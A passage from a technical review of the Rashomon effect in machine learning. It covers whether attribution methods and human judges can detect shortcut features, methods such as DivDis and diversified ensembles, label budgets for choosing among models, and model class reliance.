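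Low overlap between two models' top features does not prove that they work differently, as Apicella and colleagues point out. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) give an example from outside classification in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained networks to choose actions in simulated environments, varying only the seed. Some networks behaved identically in the environment but had different gradient-based feature rankings.

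Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether differences in attribution correspond to differences in behaviour. Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as expected. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets, one of house prices and one of wine ratings, and kept the 16 and 27 models whose error was within 15% of the best. They then checked several expected relations between SHAP or LIME attributions and the effects of shifting features:

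| Expected relation | How often it failed |
|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% on houses, 20–26% on wine |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1–2% on houses, 14% on wine |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 66–76% |
| Shifting a feature with a very low attribution has little effect | 26–33% of such features |

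The third relation matters most for a sequence of models. When two models had different top features, their sensitivity usually didn't show a corresponding difference. Top features differed in only 3–12% of comparisons, and LIME produced too few such cases on the wine data to measure. The selected models were all decision-tree methods, so the result may not apply to input gradients in neural networks. The tests also shifted one feature at a time, which can create unrealistic inputs.

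Ordinary reruns show how much difference randomness alone produces. Chak and Anderson's counts imply that two of their ordinary networks shared at least 12 of their top 25 genes on average, while the loop's networks shared none. But nobody shuffled the genes to test whether the networks' reliance on them differed as much.

### A test for a sequence of models

A sequence of models should pass the following test before a developer counts its members as different explanations:

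1. Before training, divide the features into groups that can vary separately, such as the bird and the background. Choose an accuracy tolerance and set aside test examples that play no part in training or tuning.
2. Train at least ten ordinary models with different seeds. Record their accuracy, the overlap between their attributions, and the effect of shuffling each group. The spread of these results is the noise floor.
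3. Train several models at each position in the sequence. For comparison, train models with the same weight decay and no attribution penalty, and others with a penalty on randomly chosen features.
4. Discard any model whose accuracy falls outside the tolerance.
5. Shuffle each group across the test examples, moving linked features together, and measure the changes in logits and accuracy. The penalised group's share of the total effect should fall below the range in the ordinary models, and another group's share should rise above it.
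6. Where shifted test sets exist, check the model on one in which the penalised group no longer predicts the label and on another in which only the new group does. It should beat the ordinary models on both.
7. Compare each model with all the earlier ones, since a later model can return to an old rule.

If a model's attributions exceed the noise floor but its shuffling results do not, the developer should count it as a rerun of the earlier model. Shuffling results can also exceed the floor when attributions barely change, as ActDiff's better predictions on pneumonia suggest. If nobody can name sensible feature groups in advance, the features the loop marked in each round can serve as groups. The tester can replace those features with their values from other test examples, checking that the altered examples still look like real data.

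## Choosing one model from the set

If a sequence passes this test, the developer has several models that predict well but rely on different features. Ross and colleagues suggested showing them to a domain expert, who would pick the one with the best reasons. They did not test whether experts can do this.

### Why ordinary test data cannot choose

As with the choice of penalty strength, accuracy on ordinary held-out data is a poor guide to which model to choose, because the models mostly agree on that data and the shortcuts still work there. A model that relies on a shortcut may even score higher, because the shortcut is an extra clue to the label.

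Three experiments show this. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, one classifier was trained on newsgroup posts about religion with their headers and author names, and another on posts without many of these giveaways. The shifted test used websites about religion and atheism. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes one network trained on car photographs with a white square in the corner and another trained on the same photographs without it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a faint watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then compared the resulting networks with others trained on photographs where the watermark was equally common for both animals.

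| Task | Shortcut holds: model with shortcut | Shortcut holds: other model | Shortcut fails: model with shortcut | Shortcut fails: other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (accuracy) | 94.0 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 69.0 |
| Cars with a white square (accuracy) | 98.0 | 83.5 | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Dogs with a watermark (AUC × 100) | 92.3 | 88.7 | 79.0 | 88.6 |

Anyone choosing by the first two columns of numbers would pick the worse model every time.

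The data can't settle the choice because people define the task, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that training a diverse set of models only postpones the need for outside information. The delay is still useful because a developer can train on ordinary data and bring in the outside information once, at the end, whereas many other methods need something extra during training, such as a record of which hospital each scan came from. A developer who still has no outside information by then has no reason to prefer any of the 64 models.

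### Where the information can come from

The most direct way to choose a model is to test each one on a small labelled sample from the place where it will be used. If the new hospital can label some of its own scans, the developer can count each model's mistakes on them.

Contrast examples change one feature of an input and leave the rest unchanged, as the edits to the UrbanCars images do. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that makes them for chest X-rays, but someone still has to think of the feature to vary.

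Causal knowledge can rule out a model without any new data. Ross and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma are actually at greater risk, but they had received better care, so their recorded outcomes were good. A doctor who knows this can reject every model that makes the same mistake. Even a labelled sample from another hospital might not expose the mistake if that hospital also gives patients with asthma extra care.

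An expert can read attributions without new labels or edited images, so this source takes the least work. But it depends on the expert noticing a shortcut without being told about it.

### Whether people can spot an unknown shortcut

*Why Should I Trust You?* reported an encouraging early result with a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Before seeing LIME explanations, 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. But snow is easy to recognise, and two of the ten predictions were mistakes that already hinted that the classifier relied on it.

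Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test. They trained some networks to depend on a planted signal (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To confirm that a network depended on the signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and checked that the network usually switched to the signal's class.

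They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies; TCAV, which measures how much predictions depend on a concept that the user names; or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

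| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad had some effect, since the median rating for the shortcut model was 3 with it and 4 without any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning didn't lower it further. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected shortcut first.

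Adebayo and colleagues also found that attributions can highlight a feature the model ignores. They compared input gradients on tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The network that relied on the tag scored 0.71, while the normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.76. On hand X-rays, the network that relied on the tag scored higher, as expected, but the gap was small (0.65 to 0.56). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

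*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more positive conclusion that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, based on a score it proposes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ratings, because attributions can contain information that people fail to notice.

More recent results from Clark and colleagues add to the doubts. They applied five attribution methods to their cat and dog networks and measured how much of the importance fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the label in training explained at most 3%. The methods assigned high importance to the watermark even in networks that had never seen one, and the attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter. The five methods did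 not include plain input gradients, so the result may not fully apply to the models in a penalised sequence.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives an example in which the attributions were informative but easy to misread. On photographs without the white square, the shortcut network's Grad-CAM heatmap still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, and its saliency map did so 56% of the time. Someone who knew about the square would understand why at once, but anyone else would just see a heatmap highlighting an empty corner.

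Some shortcuts are invisible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it. An expert could learn very little from even a perfectly accurate attribution for such a model.

Experts may also prefer attributions that look medically sensible. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested an automatic version of that preference. For each of 303,768 decisions per model, the study measured how concentrated the attribution was on the chest, then checked whether this score separated correct findings from false ones. For a convolutional network, the score's AUC was 0.48 at the hospital that supplied the training data, slightly worse than chance, and 0.62 at two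 hospitals in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.69. Adding the attribution score to a detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse, because the relation between sensible attributions and correct answers had reversed. The study tested individual decisions, not the choice between models, but it gives little support to a rule such as "keep the model whose attributions fall on the lungs".

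More explanation can even make people less careful. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw only the candidates' details, the model's decisions and a note on who had built it. Another also saw accuracy statistics, charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, which were all correct but didn't reveal the rule. This second group agreed with the model more often, and its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the first group. Nobody in the study fully identified the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld feature importances, which would have exposed it, so the study shows a risk of cluttered explanations but doesn't test attributions.

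### Whether comparing several models helps

All of these people judged one model at a time. Someone with a sequence of models can compare them and might notice a corner that one model uses but the next does not. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes a broader case for showing users whole Rashomon sets, so that they can apply knowledge that is hard to write into a loss function.

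The evidence on comparisons is mixed and comes mostly from pairs of models. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, people with basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers side by side, and most picked the one that did better on the websites. But words from email headers are easy to dismiss as irrelevant, and the gap in accuracy was nearly 12 points. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) reports that people also chose well when one text model was much worse than the other. The choice was much harder when both models roughly fitted people's beliefs, even with a gap of about 20 points in F1, a measure of accuracy.

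Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine-learning experience to compare two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had been trained on correct labels and the other on mislabelled cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then said which network was more likely to be right on new images. They were correct 67.8% of the time with no attributions, 66.7% with Grad-CAM and 48.9% with SmoothGrad, but 80.0% when SmoothGrad appeared only with the 32 examples. The sample was small, and none of the differences was significant by the study's test. Even with an artificial map designed to give away the answer, participants were correct only 75.6% of the time, although those who saw artificial maps were more likely to describe how the networks differed.

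Larger sets have received less attention. In *Model LineUpper* (2021), participants used feature-importance charts to choose among 16 loan models, but the study examined how they compared the models, not whether they could find a hidden shortcut. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who see a sequence of penalised models find shortcuts they would miss in a single model.

There is some reason to expect that comparing explanations would help. On images without a planted signal, Adebayo and colleagues found only weak similarity between the input gradients of normal and shortcut networks, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42, so a person comparing them could see a difference. But two ordinary networks trained from different seeds might differ just as much. Summaries over many images could help with this. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025)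 describes tables that collect the importance of named regions, such as rock or water, across a whole class. On the BAR activity photographs, these backgrounds were generally less important to a less biased model.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

The alternative to reading attributions is to look at where the models give different answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) builds a method called DivDis on this idea. DivDis needs labelled training data and a separate set of unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used.

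DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are separate final layers that each make their own prediction. Every head has to fit the training labels. On the unlabelled examples, a penalty pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence:

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the usual prediction error of each head. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads. The third is optional and keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't reduce the second term by giving every unlabelled example the same label.

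Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones show both animals equally often on both backgrounds. If one head uses the animal and another uses the background, they will agree on half of the unlabelled photographs. One head's answer then gives no information about the other's, so their mutual information is zero. If both heads use the background, their mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Two heads that always give opposite answers also have mutual information of $\ln 2$, and Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement because such heads can be using the same feature.

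To choose a head, the developer labels the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. A single photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to decide. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, they needed only one label to find the better of two heads, compared with about 32 when they labelled examples at random.

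They also showed that Grad-CAM could separate those two heads, because one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. They already knew that the vehicle was the right feature, so the result shows that the heatmaps differed, but not that a person would have spotted an unknown shortcut.

### Different predictions or different attributions

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with their own version of the input-gradient method from Teney and colleagues. In the training photographs, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. With two models each, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group and the gradient method reached 33.4%, slightly below the 34.8% of two ordinary models. However, DivDis had an important advantage because its unlabelled photographs included birds on the wrong background, while the gradient method diversifies its models using only the training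 examples. The result is therefore as much evidence about the value of those photographs as about whether to diversify predictions or attributions.

The two methods' results are closer on the four-part collages. The table shows the best model's accuracy on each part at two image sizes, using Lee and colleagues' code for both methods.

| Method | Image size | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothes | Vehicles |
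|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 16 models | 16 × 16 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 × 16 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradients, 16 models | 32 × 32 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

On the small images, the gradient method did better on two of the three harder parts, but it used four times as many models. On the larger images, it found only the digits. Lee and colleagues suggest that comparing gradients gets harder as the number of pixels grows. That fits the chessboard problem, which extra pixels would make worse. DivDis avoids this problem because two models that give the same answers have high mutual information, however different their gradients are.

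A later comparison used microscope images of tissue from a hospital that had supplied none of the training labels. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the 2022 gradient method that also penalises unnatural directions. Again, DivDis had access to a large set of unlabelled images from outside the training hospitals.

DivDis sometimes brings only small gains. On chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, where models often use a chest drain as a shortcut, it raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. On a standard set of celebrity portraits, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with group labels and 40.6% without them.

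Independent predictions don't prove that two models use different features. If scans from the new hospital look different from the training scans, a DivDis head could follow the usual shortcut on the old scans and make arbitrary predictions on the new ones. Labels would show that this head is inaccurate, but it would have taken the place of a useful one. DivDis also can't help a developer whose unlabelled data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because the heads can then differ only by making mistakes.

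### How many labels the choice takes

The number of labels needed to choose between models depends mainly on how much their accuracy differs. On the digits with a grey swatch, a model that ignores the swatch gets about 96% of the shifted test images right, and one that relies on it gets 55%. With 20 labelled images from the shifted set, they would be expected to get about 19 and 11 right. If the two models' errors are independent, the chance that the worse one ties or wins is about 1 in 2,000.

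Most real choices are closer. The best simultaneously trained model on BAR scored 67.1% and the best separately trained one 64.9%. If each model gets its own independent sample of $n$ labelled examples, the gap between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ equals 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for significance, when

$$n = 1.96^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For these two models, $n$ is about 3,600. Even with that many labels per model, the measured gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time. Passing it 80% of the time would take about 7,300 labels per model. The whole BAR test set has 654 photographs, so a gap of 2.2 points is a difference of about 14 photographs.

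Testing both models on the same photographs is more efficient, because photographs on which they give the same answer don't help show which model is more accurate. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the photographs, about 790 photographs are enough to reach the threshold, and the developer needs to label only those on which the answers differ. DivDis needs fewer labels for the same reason.

Lee and colleagues also give a general guarantee. To pick the best of $N$ models with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

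$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random examples, where $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy between the best model and the runner-up. For two models and 95% certainty, this gives 53 labels for a gap of 41 points and about 18,100 for a gap of 2.2. These numbers are higher than the earlier ones because the guarantee covers the worst case. Increasing the set from 2 models to 64 raises the second figure only to about 32,400, whereas halving the gap would quadruple it.

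Another problem with a large set is that the best score tends to be too high when labels are scarce. Suppose 64 models all have a true accuracy of 65% and make independent errors. On 20 labelled examples, the luckiest will probably get 17 or 18 right, an apparent accuracy of 85% or 90%. Models trained on the same data share many errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The developer should therefore set aside some of the shifted labels during selection and use them to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

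## Using the whole set of models

Keeping the whole set of models is sometimes more useful than choosing the best one. A developer can average the models' predictions, compare what they rely on, merge them, count them, or look for examples on which they disagree. Researchers have tested some of these uses but have only suggested others in a sentence or two.

### Averaging the predictions

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a program averages or puts to a vote. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. If $M$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

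$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

For 13 models with a correlation of 0.8, this is 82% of a single model's variance. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 17%.

Most ensemble methods try to lower the correlation by varying the training data or by penalising similar predictions on the training examples. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, used simultaneous training with the cosine penalty instead. Their aim was for models that agree on the training examples to give different answers elsewhere. They compared this with five other methods:

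- Random restarts, which train the same network from different starting weights.
- Bagging, which gives each network a random resample of the training examples.
- AdaBoost, which trains models in turn, each with more weight on earlier mistakes.
- Negative correlation learning and amended cross-entropy, which both penalise networks for making similar predictions in training.

Each network had a single hidden layer of 256 units. For each method, Ross and colleagues tried ensembles of 2 to 13 models and kept the settings with the highest AUC on validation data. They used five standard tabular datasets and split each in two ways. A random split gives training and test data of the same kind. In an extrapolation split, the networks train on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and are tested on examples from the outer half. The table gives the test AUC, and "best other" means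 the best of the four methods besides random restarts.

| Dataset | Random split: restarts | Random split: best other | Random split: trained together | Extrapolation: restarts | Extrapolation: best other | Extrapolation: trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
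| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Simultaneous training was clearly better on two of the five extrapolation splits and made little difference on the other three. The validation examples for these splits also came from the outer half. That is fair to all the methods, but a developer would need some labelled examples from the shifted data to tune an ensemble this way.

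The largest test used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database. The networks used laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Ross and colleagues trained them once on the full dataset of more than a million records and once on only 1,000.

| Method | AUC, 1,000 training cases | AUC, full data |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 0.684 | 0.750 |
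| Bagging | 0.690 | 0.751 |
| AdaBoost | 0.678 | 0.752 |
| Amended cross-entropy | 0.684 | 0.750 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.697 | 0.753 |
| Trained together | 0.711 | 0.750 |

With 1,000 cases, simultaneous training gained 0.027 over random restarts, about two-fifths of what the restarts would have gained from the full data. Errors had an average correlation of 0.1 among the simultaneously trained models, compared with 0.8 among the restarts. On the full data, simultaneous training gained nothing, and validation usually favoured the weakest penalty Ross and colleagues tried.

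### Why scarce or shifted data matter

Ross and colleagues suggest that more rules fit a small or restricted dataset, and that ordinary networks all make much the same guess about the cases it doesn't cover. The example with two equally good instruments shows why the advantage can disappear when data are plentiful. The two separated models are $0.91x_1$ and $0.91x_2$. Their average, $0.455(x_1 + x_2)$, is almost the same as the blend that ordinary training finds. Its squared error is 0.050 and the blend's is 0.048, so separating the rules and then averaging them gains nothing here.

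Suppose that ordinary networks all use $x_1$ alone, which simplicity bias might cause, and that the first instrument later breaks and gives unrelated readings with the same variance. Averaging any number of these networks gives a squared error of 1.91, which is worse than always predicting zero. The average of the two separated models has an error of 0.55, because half of its output still comes from a working instrument.

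Scarce data can probably have a similar effect without anything breaking. Some patterns in data from 1,000 patients are coincidences, and networks that all learn the same coincidence will make the same mistakes on new patients. Ross and colleagues averaged the input gradients of the networks they had trained together on 1,000 cases, and the average resembled the input gradients of a network trained on the full data. They think this resemblance may explain the higher score.

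Simultaneous training took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts. It worked well with rectifier activations, which most current image networks use, but inconsistently with older activations that level off at both ends.

*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) describes a later method that also pushes input gradients apart. The method outperformed other ensemble methods on shifted data in image classification and transfer learning. But larger networks may need less help to be diverse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Those experiments encouraged different predictions rather than different gradients, so they don't directly contradict the hospital result. They do suggest that a gain from networks with one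 hidden layer may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Untangling overlapping measurements

In the hospital study, Ross and colleagues also used the set of models to learn about the data. They showed two intensive-care clinicians how each network's predictions responded to each measurement. In the ordinary networks, higher blood urea nitrogen raised the predicted risk of death, which the clinicians expected because it can indicate kidney failure. But higher creatinine somewhat lowered the predicted risk, which confused them because high creatinine is also a sign of kidney failure.

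Overlap between two measurements can reverse a sign in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blood urea nitrogen has a correlation of 0.5 with death, creatinine has a correlation of 0.3 with death, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. If both are on the same scale, a linear model that uses both gives them the weights

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.72, \qquad \frac{0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.8^2} = -0.28.$$

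A model that used only creatinine would give it a weight of 0.3. The negative weight is correct as part of the first model, but someone who sees only that weight will think high creatinine is a good sign.

When Ross and colleagues trained two networks together, the second gave creatinine a positive association with death. The networks roughly divided the other main measurements between them. The clinicians found each network easier to understand, and comparing the two showed that creatinine overlapped with blood urea nitrogen and urine output as a sign of organ trouble.

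This is very weak evidence of clinical usefulness. Two clinicians discussed some charts, and nobody measured whether the charts changed a decision or helped a patient. The clinicians already knew that both measurements reflect kidney function, and a table of correlations might have shown the overlap with much less work. The penalty itself can also reverse a sign. With the two unequal instruments, the best orthogonal pair included a model that gave $x_2$ a negative weight, although $x_2$ was a valid measurement. So a surprising sign in one of these networks is a reason to check the data, but even a sign that matches medical knowledge doesn't prove that the network has found a cause.

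### Merging several models into one

Averaging can fail when each model has learned a separate rule and most of those rules no longer work. On the four-part collages, each test set keeps only one part informative, so an average over specialists includes mostly guesses. Teney and colleagues tried ordinary ensembling there in 2022 and found that it failed completely. Their alternative merges the parts of the input that the models use:

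1. Train several models together, with one penalty on similar gradients and another on gradients that point away from natural changes to an image.
2. Assign each pixel of each training image to the model with the largest gradient there.
3. Turn off both penalties and continue training each model on images that keep only its own pixels. Fill the other pixels with values from other images.
4. Take the two models that score highest on labelled, shifted validation images and pool their pixels. Train a new network from scratch on images that keep only the pooled pixels.
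5. Repeat step 4 for as long as accuracy rises, usually two or three times.

The table shows the results on the collages. Each figure is the average of four accuracies, one for the best model on each test set.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5 |
| Cosine penalty, 8 models | 63.0 |
| Cosine penalty, 1,024 models | 71.9 |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 76.2 |
| The same, after step 3 | 84.8 |
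| The same, after three rounds of merging | 85.4 |
| Upper bound, from training on the test conditions | 85.5 |

The cosine penalty had almost no effect with eight models, because each model satisfied it by relying on one or a few pixels. Most of the improvement came from the second penalty and from step 3. Merging added only 0.6 points, and after one round accuracy was slightly lower than before. Each merged network used only one of the four parts of the collage. Merging reunited fragments of that part, and it worked best after training 24 models, which had divided the images into finer pieces. These results therefore don't show that one network can combine four different rules. The method also learned what natural changes look like from unlabelled copies of the test images.

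Teney and colleagues then tested on the microscope images of tissue from new hospitals, using 12 linear classifiers trained on the features of a frozen network. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 74.6% with the cosine penalty, 81.6% when they also restricted gradients to natural changes, and 82.5% after fine-tuning and merging. Across this network and nine other pretrained ones, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and averaged about 7, so it depends heavily on the frozen network. Getting these scores requires picking the best classifier using the test images, though accuracy on a random 1% of those images predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

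The method also helped a little with yes-or-no questions about photographs. With three models, the best accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.7% on a standard test and from 66.5% to 72.5% on a harder test of unusual answers. When Teney and colleagues included questions with other kinds of answer, three models trained this way were no more accurate than three ordinary ones.

### Merging written explanations

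*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to explanations in words. Its method, RashomonLLM, uses a language model to make predictions from tables of data. The model first writes an explanation of the patterns in some labelled examples, with a random 20% of the features hidden. It then uses the explanation to predict other examples and revises it based on the errors. Li repeats this from about 50 differently worded prompts, splits the resulting explanations into separate claims, and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of them.

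On a dataset of bank customers, this method was 92.1% accurate at predicting who would leave, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition and 90.3% for the same language model without explanations. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on having a large set of explanations, since accuracy was 91.8% with 10, 92.1% with 50 and 92.0% with 200.

RashomonLLM keeps the language model's parameters fixed and gets its variety from the prompts and the hidden features, not from retraining under an attribution penalty. Its majority vote would also be a poor fit for find-another-explanation. If nine models in a sequence use the sky and one uses the wings, a vote discards the wings, which may be the rule the developer was looking for.

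### Counting the rules in a dataset

Ross and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the number of models in a sequence roughly measures a dataset's redundancy, but they spent only one sentence on the idea and didn't test it.

One difficulty is that the count depends on the cutoff $c$ and the penalty strength $\lambda$, as the two-instrument example showed. It also depends on the accuracy tolerance, even when the data stays the same. The second model's squared error exceeds the first's by a little over 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.2 gives a count of one and a tolerance of 0.3 gives two. A tolerance of 0.7 gives three, but the third model is a blend of the first two rules.

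Simultaneous training has the same difficulty. On the hospital data with 1,000 cases, two models with $\lambda = 1$ improved predictions about as much as 13 models with $\lambda$ near 0.005. Neither 2 nor 13 is obviously the number of rules in the records. Ross and colleagues suggest looking at how the best number of models changes with $\lambda$, because that curve might describe a dataset's ambiguity better than a single count. They did not test this either.

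Teney and colleagues suggest counting how many of the models trained together reach a low prediction error, but they also leave this to future work. Their collage images contain four planted rules, but the method gave good results with anything from 4 to 24 models. The limit of 24 matched their estimate of how many independent directions the images vary in, so a count of successful models could reflect the variety of the images more than the number of rules.

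The number of models found can still be useful for comparing datasets. If a developer fixes the settings, repeats the procedure with several seeds, and finds two models for one hospital's scans and eight for another's, the second hospital's scans probably leave more room for shortcuts. Both datasets should have a similar number of features on similar scales, and each model should pass a test of reliance before it is counted.

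### Bounding importance across all good models

Often the developer needs to know something more specific than the number of rules, such as whether an accurate model has to use a patient's race. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, answers this with a quantity called model class reliance. It starts from the reliance of one model on one feature, which they define as a ratio:

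$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss after shuffling the feature}}{\text{expected loss before}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means shuffling the feature doesn't change the loss, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much.

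For the two unequal instruments, the best linear model has a squared error of 0.077. A model that ignores $x_2$ can reach 0.091, so with any tolerance above about 0.014, a good model can ignore the second instrument. A model that ignores $x_1$ can't get below 0.333. With a tolerance of 0.2, every good model therefore relies on the first instrument to some extent, but with a tolerance of 0.3, a good model can ignore it.

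A sequence of penalised models gives one-sided evidence on the same question. If one of them predicts well and shuffling race doesn't affect it, an accurate model does not need race. If the loop finds no such model, one may still exist, because the loop can skip rules. Model class reliance covers every model in the class, including those no training run has produced. It depends on the tolerance, but not on $c$ or $\lambda$.

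Working with the whole set of models is computationally difficult. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from similarities between data points, but they leave neural networks as an open problem. A penalised search is therefore one of the few options for a neural network, even though it gives example models instead of bounds.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied kernel models that predicted its scores well. They looked at the range of how much these models relied on race and sex, and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

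### Deciding which examples to review

When labels are expensive, a set of models can help a developer decide which examples to label first. Ross and colleagues suggested in 2017 starting with the examples on which the models disagree, but this was again a single sentence with no experiment. These labels can be added to the training data to improve every model, unlike the labels DivDis uses to pick a head.

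The general idea is older, and *Activized Learning* (2011) traces the standard version to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994. Their algorithm keeps a set of classifiers that could still be correct. It requests a label only where at least two of them disagree, because a label on which they all agree would not rule any of them out.

Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, tested a version that uses the Rashomon set. Their models are sparse decision trees, short flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, because an existing algorithm can list all the near-best ones. They start with 20 labelled examples and list the trees, giving more weight to those with lower error. For each unlabelled example $x$, they calculate the entropy of the trees' votes,

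$$H(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the weighted share of trees that choose label $y$. If ten trees have equal weight, a five-to-five split has an entropy of 0.69 and a nine-to-one split has 0.33. They label the example with the highest entropy, list the trees again and repeat.

On 20 real datasets, this typically needed fewer than half as many labels as random selection to reach 70%, 80% or 90% of the possible improvement in accuracy. Committees of randomised trees were less dependable and sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random selection. Nguyen and colleagues also made artificial data whose labels followed a weighted sum of 20 features, which a short tree can't represent well. Every committee of trees did worse than random selection on this data, so disagreement among models is a poor guide to which examples to label if none of the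 models can learn the right rule.

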